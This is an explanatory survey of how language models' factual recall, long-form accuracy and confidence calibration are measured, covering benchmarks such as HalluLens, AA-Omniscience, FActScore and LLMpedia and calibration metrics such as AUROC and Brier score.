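In PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer task in Bang and colleagues' HalluLens test, a language model writes new questions from Wikipedia pages for each round of testing, so developers cannot train on the questions in advance. The pages range from obscure topics to central ones that many other articles link to, directly or indirectly. A question can be included even if no model gets it wrong.

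In the published results, GPT-4o declined about 4% of the questions and was wrong on about 45% of those it tried. Bang and colleagues call the second figure the hallucination rate, which is 100% minus attempted accuracy in the terms used here. GPT-4o was therefore right on about 53% of all the questions, compared with 34% on SimpleQA Verified. The two sets differ in other ways, but I would expect a gap in this direction when nobody has removed the easier questions. Even with those questions included, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, gave false answers to more than four in ten detailed questions about Wikipedia pages.

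Earlier tests asked about better-known facts. TriviaQA, from 2017, collected questions written by quiz enthusiasts. Natural Questions, from 2019, paired real Google searches with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. According to Haas and colleagues, both are now saturated, meaning leading models score too high for the results to distinguish between them.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues released PopQA in 2022 to measure how much a subject's popularity affects the accuracy of models' answers. They generated about 14,000 questions from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Models were more accurate on popular subjects. Larger models did better overall, but mainly because they answered more of the questions about popular subjects correctly. Their accuracy on less popular subjects improved little.

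Page views only approximate how often the training text states a fact, which probably matters more. A page may get many views because of a recent news story that the training text barely covers. The largest models in the PopQA experiments also date from the GPT-3 era, and later models have improved on rarer facts too. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on FACTS Parametric, whose questions were chosen for their less common topics.

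### AA-Omniscience and the newest models

By late 2026, every model in the tables above was about a year old or more. For newer models, the most useful figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its recall test is closed-book but not limited to Wikipedia. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, such as official technical documentation, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. The team also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough.

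The questions are meant for specialists. One is about the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and a reply of "25" counts as partially correct. Before each question, the model is instructed to answer only if it is confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. This is still a zero-shot prompt, but it encourages more caution than the question alone.

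Jackson and colleagues use the hallucination rate from the previous section, which is the share of false answers among questions not answered correctly. They include partially correct answers in the denominator. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so accuracy minus the net score equals the share of wrong answers.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, at 39% each, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Those two figures imply that it answered about 31% of the questions incorrectly and had a hallucination rate of about 49%.

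Models learned, or at least recalled, much more over the following year. On a 2026 leaderboard for the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 first, with an accuracy of 65% and a net score of 43. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, a much smaller share than Claude 4.1 Opus. But its hallucination rate works out higher, at about 63%, because although it missed far fewer questions, it guessed on a larger proportion of those it missed.

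In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy and revising ambiguous or incorrect ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades the replies. The company warns in its methodology that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, although net scores fell by only two points on average.

News coverage of version 1.1 focused on one low hallucination rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported 4.2% for Google's new model and described the model as unreleased, though Google had made it generally available three days earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). The rate depends on the model's thinking setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 11% and an accuracy of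 58% at the high setting. The company's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a hallucination rate of 4% at the medium setting, so the press figure is probably for that setting.

The 4.2% is a share of the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly, not of all the questions. Voss describes it as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so at that setting Carbon may have left up to 55% without a correct answer. It gave false answers to at most about 2.3% of all the questions (4.2% of 55%).

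The table compares this result with others on version 1.1. Figures marked "about" or given as limits are calculated from the published ones. All figures except the net score are percentages.

| Model and thinking setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | about 57 | about 12 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65 | 50 | about 17 | 48 |
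| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 11 | about 4 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 4 | about 2 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | at least 45 | 4 | at most about 2 | not given |

GPT-6 Astra, at its max setting, had a hallucination rate of 50%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. Its net score was no higher than Claude Opus 5.5's, so GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was at most about 65%.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy and the best net score, but its hallucination rate is about five times that of Gemini 4 Carbon at the high setting. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 21 more right than Carbon and about eight more wrong. Carbon would have the higher net score if the penalty for each wrong answer were about 2.7 or more.

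A model that knows little can easily get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question. On the 2026 leaderboard for the older version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Its accuracy must have been below about 36%, or it would have ranked in the top three on net score, and it was probably far lower.

### Wrong reference answers, leaked questions and causes

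Selecting for difficult questions also selects for wrong reference answers. In the third FACTS filter, an open-weight model's answer counted as right only if it matched the one Gemini 2.5 Pro had proposed. If the proposed answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly was marked wrong, and the question was kept. Suppose that 2% of the proposed answers were wrong, and that the filter kept all of those questions and a fifth of those with correct answers. About 9% of the remaining questions would then have wrong answers. The human check that follows is meant to catch these errors, so the share in the finished test should be much smaller.

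Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions in SimpleQA were faulty. Haas and colleagues filtered the set over several rounds, preferring questions that three leading models got wrong, and then removed 12% of the remaining questions in a check for conflicting sources. They may simply have applied a stricter standard, but preferring difficult questions probably also raised the share of faulty ones.

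Test questions can also have problems that remain after human checks. One public FACTS question is "cristian mijares record", and the reference answer is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. Mijares is a boxer, and the question gives no date, so the answer would be out of date if he fought again.

Errors in a test's reference answers matter more as models improve. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, that hardly affects the result for Grok 4 Fast, which gave false answers to 70% of the questions in FACTS Parametric. Gemini 4 Carbon gave false answers to about 4% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, so the same error rate there could account for up to half of its apparent hallucinations.

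Leaked questions have the opposite effect and can raise scores. Once a test is public, its questions and answers spread across the web and can end up in training text. A model may then answer correctly because it was trained on the test questions, even if it never retained the fact from Wikipedia. SimpleQA has been public since 2024. Cheng and colleagues keep half of their questions private for this reason, and Artificial Analysis dropped all 600 questions it had published from the first version of its test.

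Comparing results on public and private questions can reveal leakage only if the two sets were equally hard at first and nobody has adjusted them since. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis reports that net scores on the two sets differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models. The company chose the public questions so that results on the two sets would match, so this small difference is not evidence against leakage. If models released later do better on the public set, that gap will be more informative.

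Even a flawless test would not show why a model answered wrongly. The wrong answer "Charlie McCoy" gets the same grade whether the model never trained on the right answer, trained on it but didn't retain it, or stored it but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues designed WikiProfile to separate the last two cases by testing the same fact in more than one way.

Scores give some indirect evidence of how readily a model answers. Gemini 4 Carbon presumably has the same parameters, and therefore the same stored facts, at its medium and high settings, yet its hallucination rate is about 4% at one and 11% at the other. The difference must arise after training, when the model thinks and then answers or declines.

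## Long answers written from memory

A short question calls for one specific fact, while a request such as "Tell me about Tommy Morgan" lets the model choose which facts to give, which can help or hurt its accuracy. The model can keep to what it recalls well, for example that Morgan was an American session musician who played the harmonica. But readers expect more from a biography, such as a birthplace, a teacher, a first recording and perhaps an award. Each further detail tends to appear in fewer documents than the one before, so the model has probably learned it less well. Yet once the model has written "He was born in", the most likely continuation is still the name of a place, even if the model learned his birthplace poorly.

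Models also decline less often when asked for a long answer. Bang and colleagues gave 13 models both short questions and, in a task called LongWiki, prompts that need at least a paragraph in response. Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of the short questions but only 9% of the LongWiki prompts, and Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the short questions and 9% of the LongWiki prompts. Part of this difference comes from the topics, because the researchers left the more obscure half of their Wikipedia pages out of LongWiki.

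### Checking a text claim by claim

Most long answers are partly right, so a single grade of correct or incorrect is a poor measure of their accuracy. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later studies build on. The researchers asked models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and split each biography into short claims, each with one piece of information. For example, "Morgan was an American session musician who died in 2022" would become three claims. Human annotators then checked each claim against English Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 claims, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

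A text's factual precision is the share of its claims that the evidence supports. A model's FActScore is the average precision of the biographies it agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and its precision fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned. Perplexity AI, which searched the web, scored only 71.5%. These figures are for systems from early 2023. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so most later studies use language models to split the text into claims and check them.

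Precision takes no account of what a text leaves out. To correct for this, Bang and colleagues also report recall@32, which is the number of supported claims divided by 32, up to a maximum of 100%, and F1@32, the harmonic mean of precision and recall@32. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model writes two cautious sentences about Morgan and another writes a full page:

| Text | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall@32 | F1@32 |
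|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 100% | 16% | 27% |
| Long | 40 | 30 | 75% | 94% | 83% |

The short text has higher precision but much lower coverage. The target of 32 claims is a judgement about how much a reader wants. With a target of five, the short text would have an F1 of 100% and the long one 86%. The long text gives its reader 30 true facts, but also ten false ones that the reader can't identify.

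### The same model against different evidence

GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 13 models on LongWiki, at 71.0%, with a recall@32 of 84.9%. It did much better in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where it wrote biographies of the same 183 people Min and colleagues had used. In 100-word biographies, 94.5% of its claims were supported.

The two studies use different requests (a LongWiki prompt might ask about the effects of a particular cyclone on Réunion) and check the answers against different evidence. Bang and colleagues compare each claim with five short passages from Wikipedia, their stand-in for the training text. Zhao and colleagues start with a Wikipedia page and run a Google search for any claim the page doesn't support. One generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed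 *The Devil's Advocate*, which Wikipedia says on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

Zhao and colleagues compared checking methods by having three people with full internet access judge 786 claims. Their checker agreed with the majority verdict on 89% of claims. The automated version of FActScore agreed on only 70%, mainly because it rejected true claims that were missing from the one page it checked. A low precision score against Wikipedia alone can therefore reflect gaps in Wikipedia as well as false claims.

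Newer models do not always write more accurate long texts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, with web browsing turned off, 3.7% of claims in the FActScore biographies were false for GPT-5 with thinking, 5.6% for GPT-4o and 24.2% for o3. Yet o3 is newer than GPT-4o and far more accurate on short questions. The card's chart shows only error rates, so we can't tell from it whether o3 attempted more details, or rarer ones.

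A model also makes more errors when a request demands details that it would otherwise leave out. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* quotes a report in *Nature* that GPT-5 had an error rate of 1.4% offline on LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers. In the same report, the computer scientist Akari Asai says that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of citations wrong in a test on scientific literature.

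### An encyclopedia written from memory

Researchers chose the subjects in all these tests, but Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, let the models choose them. Each model first wrote an article on Vannevar Bush, an American engineer and wartime science administrator, and marked terms in it as links, as Wikipedia does. After a filter removed generic terms and duplicates, the model wrote articles on the remaining terms, marked links in those, and so on. Without retrieving documents, GPT-5 mini wrote about a million articles, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each. When the researchers compared 120,000 subjects from each model, only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three collections.

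A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, checked a sample of the articles by extracting up to ten claims from each and comparing them with the full Wikipedia page on the subject. It labelled each claim as supported, refuted or, if the page did not settle the matter, insufficient. Saeed and Razniewski call the supported share of all claims the true rate, which is the same quantity as precision in FActScore. They use "precision" for the supported share once the insufficient claims are excluded.

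The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that 74.7% of GPT-5 mini's claims about subjects that Wikipedia covers were true. A revised version, based on a larger collection, puts the figure at 68.4%. The share of refuted claims changed much more, as the table shows. All figures in the table are percentages of GPT-5 mini's claims.

| Articles and evidence | Version | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
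|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, Wikipedia | first | 74.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 |
| Random sample, Wikipedia | revised | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 1,000 much-edited subjects, Wikipedia | first | 84.0 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 much-edited subjects, Wikipedia | revised | 86.0 | 0.8 | 13.3 |
| Subjects without a Wikipedia page, web | revised | 57.6 | 0.6 | 41.8 |

The judging probably changed more than the writing did. In the revised version, GPT-4.1 nano may call a claim refuted only if the evidence contradicts it, and must label it insufficient if the evidence doesn't address it. The articles on much-edited subjects have the same average length and almost the same similarity to Wikipedia in both versions, so they are very likely the same texts. Yet the share of their claims judged refuted fell from 8.4% to 0.8%.

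Unverifiable claims lower the true rate but are excluded from the paper's precision, so the same random sample has a true rate of 68% and a precision of 97%. Some unverifiable claims are true. Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper about the project's website, describes an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and did not settle the other six, but web sources supported five of those.

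The evidence is too weak to support the companion paper's conclusion that the main failure of such models is "silence, not error". Wikipedia almost never lists the schools that a person did not attend, so an invented school will usually be classed as unverifiable rather than false. Between about 1% and nearly a third of GPT-5 mini's claims in the random sample could be false, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones are. The same paper says elsewhere that these unverifiable claims could be either obscure knowledge or plausible hallucination.

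The unverifiable share also grows with distance from the starting article, from 4% one link away from Vannevar Bush to 43% six links away. More distant subjects are more obscure, so Wikipedia covers them in less detail and the model has probably learned less about them, either of which could explain the rise.

The labels are reasonably reliable. Human experts agreed with GPT-4.1 nano on 88% of 99 claims checked against Wikipedia, and on 82% of those it had labelled refuted. But the refuted share is so small that it would double if the evidence contradicted 2% of the claims labelled supported.

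Saeed and Razniewski argue that fixed question sets make models look more factual than they are. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The researchers attribute much of the gap between that score and 68.4% to availability bias, meaning that question writers ask about what comes to mind and so miss large areas where a model's knowledge is weak.

That comparison is weak because MMLU offers four answers to choose from and has no equivalent of an unverifiable claim. Fixed questions can also make a model look worse, as in FACTS Parametric, which leaves out the easier ones. A comparison within LLMpedia supports the argument better. GPT-5 mini's true rate was 88.6% on subjects that all three models had written about, but 78.6% on a sample from its own collection. Llama's rates were 79.1% and 64.5%. Thinner Wikipedia pages may explain part of the drop, but a test limited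 to the subjects everyone thinks of would miss it.

### Whether one error leads to another

Min and colleagues found that precision was lower in the later parts of biographies for every system they tested. They suggested that this happens because biographies usually begin with facts that are common in training text, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors might lead to later ones. *Know When To Stop* (2024) describes biographies by Llama 2 70B that were largely correct up to some point and largely wrong after it, a pattern that either cause could produce.

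An early error can lead to others because the model continues from the text it has already written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. When asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so the models had evidently defended their first answers with claims they could otherwise reject.

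Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that an early false claim leads to later ones in biographies. They made the first sentence of each GPT-4o biography false and had the model continue from there. Precision in the second sentence was 91.5%, against 92.0% after the original opening. Across everything after the first sentence, it was 91.2% with the false opening and 90.8% with the original. In unaltered biographies, a false claim made the next claim only slightly more likely to be false, and the researchers found no significant effect on later claims.

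The decline depended on how much GPT-4o had to write about one topic, rather than on length alone. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92% accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words of other material. Precision was 86.0% when the model wrote 400 words about early life and another 400 about career, but 88.3% when each 400-word text covered both topics. Zhao and colleagues call this facts exhaustion, in which the model runs out of facts it can produce reliably and fills the remaining space with less certain details.

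The share of claims that were true fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. If both contain the same number of claims per word, a 500-word biography is five times as long but has between eight and nine times as many false claims.

The experiment with false openings used only GPT-4o, and the changes may have been too minor to cause further errors. The published example changes Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and hardly anything else in a biography depends on that date. By contrast, if a model credits a musician with an album that doesn't exist, any release date it adds will be wrong too. The annotators for FActScore labelled about 10% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies irrelevant, mostly because the claim depended on an earlier unsupported one.

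Errors spread more clearly in some other kinds of text. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) used computer-generated tasks in areas such as logic, mathematics and code, where a program can check every part of the answer. Corrupting earlier parts of an answer led models to make more mistakes later. The correctness of all the preceding text mattered more than that of the most recent part, so one false sentence at the start of a biography may be too little to have much effect.

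Correcting an early error does not always prevent later ones. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 wrong answers from three models, replaced the first false fact in each with the correct one, and had the models rewrite the rest. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing the false fact with a different false fact worked about as well, so the improvement did not depend on the new fact being true. When the researchers asked for the missing fact on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so the first error was rarely a slip over a fact the model could otherwise recall.

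## How well expressed confidence matches correctness

A false answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. Someone who reads "possibly Charlie McCoy, but I'm not sure" will probably check the name before repeating it, while someone who reads just "Charlie McCoy" may not.

A model is overconfident on a set of answers if its average confidence in them is higher than the share that are correct. If its confidence averages 85% over 200 answers and 120 of them are right, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. A single wrong answer doesn't show overconfidence, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

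Researchers use four signals of a model's confidence:

- *Hedging* is wording such as "I think" or "possibly" that the model adds unprompted. It is usually the only one of the four that ordinary users see.
- *Stated confidence* is a percentage, or a phrase such as "almost certain", that the model gives when the prompt asks for it.
- *Answer probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer.
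- *Agreement* is how often the model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question many times.

Answer probability and agreement are closely related, but agreement combines different wordings. "Charlie McCoy" and "It was Charlie McCoy" have separate probabilities, but both count towards agreement on McCoy. Stated confidence can differ from either measure. The model generates "90%" token by token like any other text, so the number need not match the probability of the name before it.

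### Calibration error and AUROC

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, two of which are right.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort *N* answers into bands of similar confidence. If band *m* has *n*ₘ answers, the error is the sum over all bands of (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|. In the example, the gaps are 10 points (80% against 90%) and 20 points (40% against 60%). Each band holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 15 points.

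AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

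A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and the score reflects both calibration and separation. The table shows how the measures change if the model gives the same ten answers with different confidence.

| Confidence in the two groups | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
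|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 15 points | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. To abstain on the right questions, a model needs a signal with a high AUROC.

### Hedging

Models seldom hedge their wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B. They asked each question in a complete form and in an incomplete form that left out its main subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The reference answer stayed the same, so a model that answered the incomplete form had to guess the missing subject. The researchers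 used zero-shot prompts and turned thinking off or down to its lowest setting.

Two raters labelled each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely"). All figures in the table are percentages.

| Outcome | Complete questions | Incomplete questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9 | 31.8 |
| Wrong answer | 38.5 | 34.5 |
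| Request for clarification or refusal | 1.7 | 33.7 |
| Wrong among attempted answers | 39.1 | 52.0 |
| Hedged among wrong answers | 22.3 | 27.3 |

Across both forms, 75.3% of wrong answers were unhedged. Nearly all of these were in the qualified group, and only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive. Most false answers therefore read like ordinary statements of fact, though some contained a weak hedge such as "likely". The unhedged share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

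Hedging was a weak sign that an answer was wrong. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these two rates, which gives about 0.57. The published figure, for the three-level scale, is 0.56. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the unhedged ones.

Removing the subject from a question raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. Wrong answers as a share of all questions fell slightly, because the models asked for clarification about a third of the time. In the 469 cases where a model answered both forms of a question, it was right only on the complete form in 97 and only on the incomplete form in 20, so the models' choice of which questions to answer doesn't fully explain the higher error rate. The models hedged wrong answers to incomplete questions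 only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

Only 59 of the 142 questions come from TriviaQA, the source closest to a plain test of recall. The other sources are TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions and supplies 34 questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that supplies 49. The models got 18.4% of the complete TriviaQA questions wrong, so about four-fifths of their wrong answers to complete questions came from the other two sources. The 75.3% figure is therefore weak evidence about questions like the one about the harmonica. Fourteen of the MMLU questions referred to answer options that the prompt did not show. Excluding those 14 questions, the error rate rose from 34.1% to 48.8% when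 the subject was missing.

Sadi and colleagues registered their plan before scoring any replies, and they list nine departures from it, several of which affect the hedging result. The raters at first agreed only moderately on the hedging labels, with a kappa of 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). After rereading the definitions and rescoring the replies, they agreed completely. The plan was for both raters to score every reply, but each scored about half, with 600 in common, and they kept no record of how they settled disagreements. The team also dropped a set of 30 questions about events after the models' training, and a planned test that would have asked the same questions repeatedly. That test would have allowed a comparison of hedging with agreement among a model's repeated answers.

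The error rates also depend on the researchers' decision to relabel 247 replies as abstentions. They did this after a review that used an AI assistant, because both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. They had also collected all the replies a second time because the first set of prompts was faulty, and they replaced the simpler statistical tests in their original scripts with the registered ones. The last two departures were in separate tests of how models respond to a user's stated identity, where the researchers excluded four failed requests and measured the length of answers instead of their completeness.

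### Answer probability before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found a much stronger signal of correctness in the probabilities that models assign to their answers. Their paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, covers models with up to 52 billion parameters, mostly before post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy.

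For open questions, the researchers sampled an answer from the model, then asked the same model whether that answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". It was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included 20 worked examples, but poorly calibrated and usually near 50% when the prompt included none. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question helped it judge any one of them.

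They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were right as the target. On new TriviaQA questions, this prediction had an AUROC of 0.864. It transferred unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on story completion. A predictor could score well just by learning which questions are hard for any model, so they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions partly reflected what that particular model could answer.

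OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on multiple-choice exam questions. Before post-training, the probability the model gave its chosen option was close to the share of correct answers, but afterwards the match was clearly worse.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in a model trained with human feedback, and they largely fixed it by setting the temperature to 2.5. Temperature flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At 2.5, a 95% to 5% split between two options becomes about 76% to 24%.

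*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tuned the temperature in the same way for SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. According to the paper, rescaling reduces calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order of confidence.

Post-training may therefore inflate a model's confidence while leaving it able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Consistent with this, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o's confidence on 5,000 TriviaQA questions. That is far above the 0.56 for hedging, although the models and questions differ.

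Newer open-weight models show the same loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, each before and after post-training. All six became more accurate, but their average calibration error rose from about 6 points to 22. Post-training itself accounted for 13 points of the increase, and the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, added nearly 3. The increase varied widely, with Llama 3.1 70B going from 6 points to 11 and Gemma 3 4B from 6 to 42.

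The same researchers found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed an answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 points higher when it was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they measured confidence. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the calibration error without retraining.

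### Why pretraining calibrates a model and rewards undo it

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested how well models' confidence matches their correctness on open questions, which, unlike multiple-choice questions, don't show the model the right answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. A small model gets most SimpleQA questions wrong, but its answers also vary widely, so its measured confidence is low. Post-trained models were mostly overconfident.

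Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration through the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its favoured answer on a class of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one alternative, the average loss is −(0.6 log 0.7 + 0.4 log 0.3), or about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to about 0.673. Training should find improvements this simple, so a well-trained model should have few left. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss, but they have only partial proofs that real training reaches this point. The argument also requires the model to be able to predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing, which is plausible for a short factual question.

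Reinforcement learning can reward a model for always giving its likeliest answer, even when that answer is uncertain. If a right answer earns one point and the model's two candidates have a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, choosing between them in those proportions earns 0.52 points on average, while always giving the likelier one earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, so agreement between its repeated answers climbs towards 100% while accuracy rises only to 60%. Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong create a similar incentive to guess.

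A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B supports this account. The pretrained version and one trained further to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on preferences between replies was not. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to a question's wording than the pretrained version. The loss of calibration may be avoidable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes an extra reward during reinforcement learning when correct answers to a question agree with one another and wrong ones disagree, so that agreement remains a sign of correctness.

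### Percentages that models state

The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a commercial model is to ask for a percentage, but small models' percentages are nearly useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's percentages on TriviaQA had a Brier score of 0.272, about the same as random percentages (0.275). The percentages from gpt-oss-20b were much better, with a score of 0.120. P(True) was more informative than stated confidence for the Olmo model but worse than random for Qwen3-8B, so no single signal is best for every model.

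The confidence percentages that larger models give usually rise with accuracy but remain too high. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found this for every model it tested on short questions about software development, modelled on SimpleQA. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) measured GPT-4.1's confidence in its main answers to SimpleQA questions and in ten alternatives it had invented for each. Only one answer to a question can be correct, so the figures should add up to no more than 100%, but the total tended to be higher on questions GPT-4.1 got wrong than on those it got right. When the model is unsure, it seems to accept any answer it is shown more readily, including a false one.

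More accurate models aren't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) collected stated confidence from 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence. The questions cover spatial reasoning, mathematics, word lookup and things nobody could know, so the models may rank differently on facts from Wikipedia.

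Thinking makes a model's stated confidence match its correctness more closely, even when it adds little accuracy. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to think at length with ordinary models built on the same base model. Each model chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The table gives results for two pairs on TriviaQA and on NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous questions from Natural Questions. Accuracy is in percent and calibration error in percentage points.

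| Model | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | TriviaQA | 81.4 | 8.4 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1 (thinking) | TriviaQA | 82.4 | 2.9 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | TriviaQA | 71.8 | 12.9 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (thinking) | TriviaQA | 72.7 | 4.2 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4 | NonambigQA | 64.0 | 24.6 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (thinking) | NonambigQA | 57.0 | 20.9 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | NonambigQA | 51.7 | 29.7 | 0.720 |
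| R1-Distill-Qwen (thinking) | NonambigQA | 49.1 | 19.5 | 0.749 |

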